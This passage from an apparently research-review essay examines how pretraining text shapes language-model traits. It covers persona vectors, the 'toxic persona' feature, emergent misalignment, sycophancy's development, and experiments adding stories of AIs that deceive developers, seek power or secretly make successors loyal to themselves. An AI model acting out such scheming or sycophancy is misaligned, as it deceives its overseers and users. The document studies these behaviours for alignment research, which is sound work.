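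| Inventive Technologist (Hacker News, GitHub) | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 | 4.6% | 0.079 |
| Patent Strategist (philosophy, court documents) | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 | 2.5% | 0.064 |
| Cultural Scholar (classic books, Wikipedia) | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 0.8% | 0.124 |
| Technical Communicator (Stack Exchange, GitHub) | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 | 5.2% | 0.069 |
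| Business Advisor (Enron emails, two forums) | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 | 6.1% | 0.082 |
| Health Advisor (medical papers, Wikipedia) | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 0.9% | 0.084 |
| Scientific Scholar (preprints, philosophy, grants) | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 | 3.8% | 0.059 |
| Scientific Mathematician (preprints, mathematics) | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 | 12.1% | 0.050 |
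| Legal Analyst (court documents) | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 4.2% | 0.059 |
| Biomedical Expert (grants, medical papers) | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.8% | 0.074 |

Wang and colleagues claim that features of the text cause the models' traits, but their correlations across the eleven models don't support this. They expected text with many commands to make a model more extraverted and text with a varied vocabulary to make it more open, but both correlations are negative (−0.32 and −0.13). They also expected longer sentences to go with conscientiousness (0.34), stronger swings of sentiment with neuroticism (−0.32), and impersonal writing with low agreeableness (−0.09). With only eleven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the largest of these is 0.34.

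The paper explains the exceptions one at a time. The Scientific Mathematician's text had by far the most commands, but the model's extraversion was only 2.99. The researchers attribute this to mathematicians' habit of writing "we", which they think made the model agreeable instead. The Technical Communicator's text was also full of personal pronouns, but that model had low agreeableness, which they attribute to the frustrated tone of technical forums. These explanations may be right, but with five text features and eleven models, some feature will be available to explain almost any result.

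The scores may reflect very little personality. A model that picked answers at random would average 3 on every trait, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The models' averages range from 2.75 to 3.46, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.58. Base models often ignore questions, so these models may have been answering almost at random.

All eleven models also scored lower on extraversion than the original. Since classic books, court documents and computer code all moved the score in the same direction, the most likely cause is further training itself, the second bracket in the formula. The experiment shows that continued pretraining changes answers to a questionnaire, but not that particular kinds of writing produce matching kinds of character.

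### Popular tweets and dark traits

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, did use control text. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (over 500 likes, replies and shares), while control posts were long (over 100 tokens) and had no engagement. In the second, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as either junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, or thoughtful writing. Its labels agreed with human labels 76% of the time.

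The researchers trained four chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1.22 million tokens of junk or control posts in three passes, then on 5,000 instruction examples. They then tested the models with TRAIT, in which a model chooses what to do in concrete situations. This is closer to measuring behavior than having the model rate itself on a list of adjectives, though the situations are hypothetical and the answers are multiple-choice.

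The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on mixes of junk and control posts in different proportions. These are the results for the first definition, on scales from 0 to 100. The reasoning score is accuracy on school science questions when the model reasons step by step.

| Share of junk | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 2.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
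| 0% (control posts only) | 39.7 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| 20% | 39.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
| 50% | 29.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| 80% | 74.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 66.8 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 75.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 57.2 |

Reasoning and agreeableness fell steadily as the share of junk rose, which is good evidence that the junk caused the change. Psychopathy changed much less steadily, and was lower with equal parts junk and control posts than with no junk. It rose by 73.5 points in total, but training on control posts alone raised it by 37.5, so the junk accounts for only 36 points.

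The second definition gave even stranger results. Psychopathy scores were 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with pure junk. Agreeableness was 82.0 after pure junk and 70.6 after pure control posts. Clickbait and conspiracy theories apparently made the model more agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model takes on the personality expressed in its training text.

Xing and colleagues did not measure how hostile or selfish the posts were, so the experiment can't show that the models inherited these traits from the people who wrote them. Length may explain part of the results. When the researchers separated length from popularity, the two parts of the first definition, training on short rather than long posts raised the risk score for harmful requests by 28.6 points, while training on popular rather than unpopular posts raised it by 6.4. Much of the loss in reasoning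 came from models that answered without working through the problem, as one might expect after training on very short texts.

The damage was hard to undo. Even after training on ten times as many instruction examples, the model scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning. The researchers report recovery results only for abilities and safety, so it is unknown whether the personality scores would have recovered.

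### Doses, effect sizes and text seen last

| Experiment | Model | Text altered or added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Pythia, several sizes | 21 or 63 billion tokens | Lower scores for gender bias |
| Feng and colleagues | RoBERTa | Partisan Reddit posts | 1.60 points on average on a 20-point social scale |
| Waight and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | At most 3.3 million tokens (6,400 examples) | Nearly 80% of answers more favourable than the original's, where 50% means no change |
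| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 68.6 million tokens | At most 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 5, without a control text |
| Xing and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.22 million tokens, three times | 11 points of agreeableness and 36 of psychopathy out of 100, against control posts |

The measures differ too much to rank the effects exactly, but more training text clearly did not produce larger effects. The Pile models were trained on 56 times as many tokens as the Twitter models, yet their scores changed less. One reason may be that court documents and medical papers contain little about how to treat people. Scripted news repeats the same claims about the same few subjects, so a small amount could be enough to teach a model a stance. Training settings also matter. The state media experiment used a learning rate ten times that of the Pile experiment, but applied it to far fewer parameters.

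Model size doesn't predict the strength of these effects in any simple way either. The pronoun swap had more effect on larger models, and the gap between languages was wider in larger commercial models. But the continued-pretraining experiments all used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows how much scripted news it would take to change a current frontier model.

The most serious limit concerns order. In all these experiments the altered text came at the end of pretraining or after it, and a network can overwrite what it learned earlier. A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each training step moves a model's stance $s$ a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the stance $x_t$ of the current text:

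$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\,(x_t - s_t).$$

The last $k$ steps then determine a share $1-(1-\eta)^k$ of the final stance. With $\eta = 0.001$, the last thousand steps determine 63% of it. If the same thousand steps were spread evenly among a million others, they would determine about 0.1%.

Real training is more complicated than this, because a network can keep one stance for Chinese prompts and another for English ones, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. The evidence on order is mixed. Waight and colleagues cite research in which models memorised more of the phrases they saw late in training, and warn that, for this reason, their own experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. But Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in Pythia's training made no difference to whether the model memorised it.

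These experiments could also underestimate the influence of pretraining text. Feng and colleagues suspect that their shifts were small because a finished model's leanings are hard to change. If so, the same partisan text might have had more influence while those leanings were forming. Experiments that add text about AI during pretraining avoid part of this problem. For ordinary human writing, there is good evidence that text can shift a model's stances in the expected direction, but still no reliable estimate of how much a given share of the corpus contributes.

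## When character traits form inside the model

Experiments that alter the text late in training can't show when a trait first forms. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and a test that works on models that can't yet answer a questionnaire. For the test, they mostly use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks a trait. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

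### How to make a persona vector

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand in the smaller OLMo 3 model. The list passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), each of which adds something to the numbers, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer. Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and "direction" means the same thing in both.

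To make a vector for malice, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one asking for malice and one for kindness. A second language model judges the answers, and the researchers keep those that show what the instruction asked for. At one layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference:

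$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Anything the malicious and kind answers have in common, such as their subject, roughly cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers add a scaled copy of $v$ to the activations $h$ at that layer while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert$ is the vector's length, $\mu$ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. A negative $c$ pushes away from the trait. Chen and colleagues added a plain multiple of $v$. The rescaling by $\mu$ came later, because activations change a lot in length during pretraining, and without it the same push would be stronger relative to the activations at some checkpoints than at others.

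Suppose a model had only two activations per token. They average (4, 2) over the malicious answers and (1, 6) over the kind ones, so $v$ = (4, 2) − (1, 6) = (3, −4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, −0.8). At a token in the middle of a neutral answer, the activations are (2, 5). With $\mu$ = 6 and $c$ = 0.5, steering adds 0.5 × 6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.8, −2.4), and the activations become (3.8, 2.6).

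The same vector can also measure malice without causing it. The neutral answer's projection onto the vector is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × (−0.8) = −2.8. On this scale, the kind answers average −4.2 and the malicious ones 0.8. Steering with a coefficient of 0.5 moves the neutral answer to 0.2, most of the way to the malicious average. That is a strong effect, and the steering is applied again at every token.

### Four personas over six trillion tokens

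In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues made persona vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas. They did this at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens to the end of midtraining at about 6.1 trillion. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind, and had the model continue openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

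For each persona, the researchers combined 20 openings with five pairs of descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. They then steered the model on 20 other openings, without describing Alex, and measured how much the trait score rose. After 21 billion tokens of training, the unsteered model wrote that Alex, faced with business competitors, "would be producing a lot of things that nobody else could produce". With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

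The first two checkpoints yielded no vectors, because the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait. At 12.6 billion tokens, the method produced vectors for three of the four personas. That is 0.22% of pretraining according to the paper, but it is still about as much text as 90,000 novels. The method also needs a model that can already write coherent, malicious text, so the timing partly reflects when OLMo 3 learned to write, and the directions may have existed earlier.

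The first number in each table cell is how much the trait score rises when the vector steers the checkpoint it came from. The second is how much the score rises when the same vector steers the finished assistant. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically significant.

| Tokens seen | Evil | Impolite | Sycophantic | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 / 0.1 | 16.9 / 0.8* | 12.1 / 4.7 | no vector |
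| 210 billion | 17.8 / 5.2 | 11.4 / −0.1* | 7.2 / 9.0 | 1.8* / 0.2 |
| 2.97 trillion | 17.6 / 4.8 | 25.4 / 6.3 | 13.6 / 11.1 | 8.2 / 1.3 |
| 6.08 trillion | 16.5 / 11.3 | 38.1 / 9.6 | 16.2 / 7.1 | 5.3 / 1.2 |

According to the paper, evil is at full strength by about 12 billion tokens. That is slightly too early, because its effect roughly doubled by 29 billion, then varied between 10 and 20 points with no clear trend. Impoliteness kept growing, while humour had barely appeared by the end. The paper's explanation is that malice is common online and easy to imitate, while jokes take more skill. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how common each trait is in the corpus. The experiments also steered humour more gently ($c$ = 0.3 instead of 0.5), which must account for some of the difference.

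To check whether any strong intervention would have the same effect, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried random directions and vectors made from the same answers with shuffled labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls.

The vectors kept changing direction as training went on, though most of the change happened early. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, so they were clearly related but about 73 degrees apart. Sadism also became more common in the malicious continuations as pretraining progressed.

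Moral distinctions also appear early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies simple classifiers to the activations of 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. After the model had trained for 1,000 steps, the classifiers could separate sentences that differed in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". They needed a checkpoint from about step 5,000 when the moral meaning depended on several words together. A model apparently learns vocabulary first, and the earliest evil vectors may likewise capture lurid words more than a character. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that post-training selectively rewires this moral structure but does not create it.

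### Early vectors in the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the finished assistant, but the size of the effect varies by trait. Early sycophancy vectors have a modest effect. The earliest evil vector raised the evil score by 0.09 points out of 100, too little for anyone reading the answers to notice. That change is statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered assistant scores almost exactly zero every time. Impolite vectors had no reliable effect until about 3 trillion tokens of training.

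The angles partly explain this weakness. A vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with the final direction pushes the model only 30% as far along it as a vector of the same length pointing exactly that way. Vectors from the end of pretraining steer the assistant much better, which is good evidence that post-training reuses directions from pretraining. But the paper also recommends intervening in the earliest stages of pretraining, and the early vectors give that advice little support because most of their change in direction was still to come.

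Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. The fairest comparison uses the same vectors, from the end of pretraining, at each later stage:

| Stage steered | Evil | Impolite | Sycophantic | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.0 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| After preference optimisation | 12.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Finished assistant | 11.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 1.2 |

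Preference optimisation roughly halved three of the four effects, and reinforcement learning changed most of them little. The results were less consistent when the researchers made a new vector at each stage. The impolite effect fell from 38.1 to 2.5 after fine-tuning on polite dialogues, then rose to 17.8 after preference optimisation. The finished assistant was also slightly easier to steer towards evil with its own vector than the base model was with its own (19.4 against 16.5). "Suppression" therefore fairly describes the change from one post-training stage to the next, but not the change from base model to assistant.

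The researchers repeated the work on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to check the 0.22% figure. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already worked at that checkpoint, and vectors for sycophancy worked soon after. Early vectors again had weak effects on the finished assistant. The effect of the sycophancy vector grew from 3.5 points (not significant) to 29.8 points when the vector came from the end of pretraining. The evil vectors never had much effect.

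### The "toxic persona" feature

Researchers build a persona vector from a trait they have already named. In their study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead found directions first and worked out what they represented afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions called features. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

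Researchers compared the activity of GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. Ten strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat logs, prompts telling a chatbot to adopt an unrestrained persona. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

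The feature was also more sensitive than a behavioural test. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. But the feature doesn't cover all misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a sarcasm feature was better at producing.

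Named traits seem to consist of more specific features. Marks and colleagues recount that Chen and colleagues broke their evil vector down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which is active on pretraining text of that kind. Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning data moves a model along its persona vectors, as instructions and examples in the prompt do. If prompts and training act on the same vectors, fine-tuning may work partly like a permanent prompt, which fits the learned-characters view.

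In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. One feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried them. The web pages that activated the harmful features were largely stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Evidently, a feature can respond to a kind of text that is not enough to produce misalignment, at least when the model is trained on it as late as fine-tuning.

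### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant is a persona too, so it should also have a direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five different instructions per role, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical or bohemian characters (bard, trickster, leviathan) to sober professional ones (reviewer, analyst, consultant). The default Assistant was within 3% of the professional end.

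Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles. This is the persona vector formula, with the other roles in place of the opposite trait. Steering Qwen away from the Assistant made it misidentify itself. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Chinese company Alibaba, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose.

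They also ran two tests on base models. In the first, they ran the base version of Gemma on role-playing answers written by the chat version, and the roles differed along nearly the same directions as in the chat version. In the second, they steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama with the chat versions' axes and had them complete sentences beginning "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". The completions included more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose, and more words like "friendly" and "kind". This suggests that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned. However, because chat models supplied the text in one test and the axis in the other, the tests don't show that a base model generating its own text distinguishes characters mainly by how much they resemble an assistant.

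The models don't reliably stay near the Assistant's end of the axis. In long simulated conversations, they stayed near it when the subject was code, but drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Preventing the activations from dropping below a typical Assistant level cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

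### Able to show a trait, or inclined to

A working persona vector shows that a model can express a trait, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will do so by default. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 3 had a working evil vector, yet its unsteered continuations about Alex scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil. On the later-training view, the ability to express a character already comes from the corpus, so early vectors don't count against that view unless they also predict what the model does without steering.

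Steering effects may be misleading evidence of a model's usual character, because a large effect often marks a trait the model can express but normally doesn't. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to make steering vectors for 53 traits in two chat models. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added at most 10, and "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10. All nine traits of a good working agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural. The largest gains came from traits the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain 10 points.

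Sycophantic behaviour can increase sharply long after the sycophantic vector becomes usable. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories a moral question and a prewritten verdict, then had a user disagree with the verdict. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pretraining, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced text containing instructions, that difference reached 59 points. The vector had been usable since 12.6 billion tokens, almost 6 trillion tokens before this increase. In Apertus 8B, the effect of disagreement stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

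OLMo 3 became harder to steer towards sycophancy during preference optimisation, but its behaviour became more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model afterwards gave in more than twice as often to users who insisted it was wrong. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found smaller rises, of 2 to 4 points, on three other tests of sycophancy. The tests measure somewhat different things, and a model that already flatters has less room to be pushed further, so a fall in the steering effect is not evidence that the trait has weakened.

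A disposition should hold across settings, but a vector's effect often depends on the persona the model is playing or the kind of text it is writing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector for the Assistant's preferences that seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that they lost much of their effect when the model was writing summaries or emails instead of answering the kind of prompt the vectors came from.

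### How far to trust the instruments

Most of these scores come from a language model acting as judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked theirs against people, who agreed with it 91% of the time, but only on easy pairs, in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. When they repeated the evil experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, the vectors for each persona pointed in almost the same direction (cosines of at least 0.93 with the main method), but the evil score for one condition rose from about 20 to 48. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research usually relies on a single judge whose reliability is not well established. The order in which traits appear is therefore safer to quote than the size of any effect.

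The choice of layer also matters. In the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, every feature that caused misalignment was in the middle layers. The OLMo 3 study used layer 16 for three personas and layer 20 for humour at every checkpoint. This keeps the comparison between checkpoints fair, but it would miss a trait that an early checkpoint represents in a different layer.

The evidence for each model also comes from a single training run. OLMo 3's sycophantic effect fell from 36.2 points at one checkpoint to 16.2 at the next, only 50 billion tokens later, and without a second run nobody can tell how much of that drop is due to chance. Measurement can create false patterns too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports regular spikes in a model's moral development that vanished once the researchers fixed the random seed of their classifier.

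Successful steering also does not identify the one direction a model uses. Vectors for evil made from descriptions, dialogues and stories all steered OLMo 3, though the cosine similarities between them were below 0.5. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random direction at right angles to a vector for politeness, formality or sentiment made almost no difference to the result.

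Marks and colleagues raise a broader worry that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones formed in post-training. Current tools would then mostly find reuse, which they compare to searching under a streetlight, and the learned-characters view would look better supported than it is. The toxic persona study is vulnerable to this problem because its dictionary was learned from pretraining text and has to describe everything in terms of that text. Tools designed to find new features can make the opposite mistake and count reused features as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that many features that seemed to exist only in a chat model were also present in the base model, and looked new only because of the method.

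Persona vectors are also limited to traits that researchers can describe and a judge can recognise. If reinforcement learning gave a model a disposition that no human character has and no ordinary word describes, none of these vectors would be designed to detect it.

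## Whether traits learned from the corpus survive later training

Persona vectors from the end of pretraining still steer the finished assistant, so a model's ability to express a trait survives post-training. Post-training on dialogues and rewards may still remove the trait from the model's everyday behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers give models with different pretraining the same post-training and check whether they still behave differently.

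### Swapping the instruction data

*Instructed to Bias* left it unclear whether instruction tuning teaches models human-like errors of reasoning or brings out errors they had already learned. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these explanations by training two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on both their own usual instruction dataset and the other's. OLMo's is Tulu 2, a set of conversations, and T5's is Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset with three different random seeds, which made 12 models.

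The score of a model on one bias can be written as

$$b_{ijk} = \mu + p_i + d_j + (pd)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $p_i$ the effect of base model $i$, $d_j$ the effect of instruction dataset $j$, $(pd)_{ij}$ anything peculiar to that combination, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ the effect of chance in run $k$. In an ordinary comparison of two chatbots, $p$ and $d$ change together, so nobody can tell them apart. Crossing them lets each vary while the other stays the same.

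The researchers measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between the models' points.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | How much closer within a group |
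|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

Models with the same base model were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Clustering the models using only their scores on individual scenarios also grouped them by base model, with two exceptions. But 11% is a small difference, and most of the variation between models comes from something else. The paper's conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes these biases is right as a comparison with instruction data, but it overstates how strongly the biases were inherited.

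The base models hardly showed these biases. On the certainty effect and one test of belief bias, base OLMo scored 0.00 and 0.04. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, and T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. When the fine-tuning was swapped, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones. The models therefore retained mainly a tendency to react to fine-tuning in a certain way, which testing the base models alone would not have revealed.

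The design has some weaknesses. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so $p_i$ covers all three. Both are small, old models, and the experiment included no reinforcement learning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank fine-tuning), which could make the effects of pretraining look more durable than they are. They partly addressed this by examining versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by base model.

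### Stories about AI

Researchers have argued most about text that describes AI itself, much of which concerns machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that training on such text could make models behave that way. This is known as self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of developers or users. Turner called the idea still "pretty hypothetical", as quoted in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and the AI Futures Project thinks that later training largely overrides the effect of such text.

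*Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The researchers prepared four corpora:

- ordinary, unfiltered text
- the same text without documents that mention AI or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of it
- unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which AIs misbehave
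- unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which AIs behave well in similar situations

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens and took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and plot summaries.

To measure the result, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each offer an AI two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated nearly 3,000 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. They generated none for the other 1,503, which they based on a textbook, so these held-out questions test whether the effect extends to scenarios that the documents don't cover.

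All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed OLMo 3's recipe without the reinforcement learning: two passes through 2.15 million dialogues, then preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs. The researchers also trained other versions on the added documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the tests after post-training, the researchers used a prompt that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

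| Text about AI | Matched questions, base model | Matched, after post-training | Difference remaining | Held-out questions, base model | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% | – | 40% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 21% | Reversed | 40% | 15% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 39% | 60% | 38% |
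| Negative, after midtraining | 74% | 43% | 32% | 68% | 38% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 9% | 68% | 6% | 7% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 51% | 4% | 13% |
| Positive, after midtraining | 1% | 9% | 55% | 1% | 9% |

The fourth column compares each model's distance from the unfiltered one before and after post-training. If $m$ and $u$ are the two models' rates before it, and $m'$ and $u'$ their rates after it, the share that remains is

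$$\frac{m' - u'}{m - u}.$$

For positive text throughout training, this is (9.3 − 33.5) / (9.2 − 44.7), or 68%. The measure is rough because the prompt also changed between the two tests.

By this measure, between a third and two thirds of the effect usually survived. That is a substantial share after post-training on more than two million dialogues, and it counts against the strongest form of the later-training view. But the dialogues had little to do with the trait. Their safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests and toxic language, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. The researchers attribute the positive model's small rise from 9% to 13% when they left out the system prompt to this mismatch. Reinforcement learning can't change the relative odds of two replies that receive the same reward, and training on these dialogues may have had a similarly limited effect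 on the trait.

#### What does 45% mean?

The unfiltered model's 45% score does not show a strong inclination to misbehave. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always chose the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency of the base models to choose by position. It may have had trouble telling the options apart, and the rise to 51% with negative text could mean that the model had an even weaker preference. The scores of 74% and 1% can't come from guessing, so text about AI can shift a model's choices in either direction.

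Text added at the end of training affected the base model much more than text spread throughout. About 500 million tokens of negative documents after midtraining raised the rate to 74%, while 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout training raised it only to 51%. After post-training, early and late positive text gave similar results, so the timing of positive text mattered less for the finished model.

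Ordinary training can apparently have the same effect as the positive documents. With the same prompt, the released chat versions of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8%, 13% and 19% of the time. None of them was trained on the positive documents, yet OLMo 2 chose it slightly less often than the model given positive text throughout training. The 25-point gap between that model and the unfiltered one may therefore partly reflect how little training the unfiltered model had, since OLMo 3 was trained on more than ten times as much text.

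The effect on general character was also weaker than the effect on these questions. Before post-training, the model trained with positive text scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but post-training removed most of these differences. A model can apparently retain what it learned about how AIs act in a dilemma without retaining much of the accompanying personality.

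#### The negative text that seemed to help

The model with negative text throughout training started as the worst of the four main models but ended at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. If models simply absorbed the conduct their corpus describes, and post-training removed some of it, this model should have stayed above the unfiltered one.

The researchers suggest that a model trained on plenty of bad examples represents bad behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. This is plausible on the learned-characters view, since training can only turn the model away from a bad character that it can distinguish from others. But the models given negative text late should also have represented that character clearly, and they ended at 42% and 43%. Perhaps the effect requires ten times as many documents, or earlier exposure to them. The first model's rate also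 fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of negative documents stayed the same. The researchers couldn't explain this drop, and because they trained each model only once, it may be an accident of that run.

### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model much closer to a commercial product, the size of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents, a second on the same amount of the negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

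On the two-option questions, the positive copy behaved best and the negative copy worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three copies behaved much better than the small models had.

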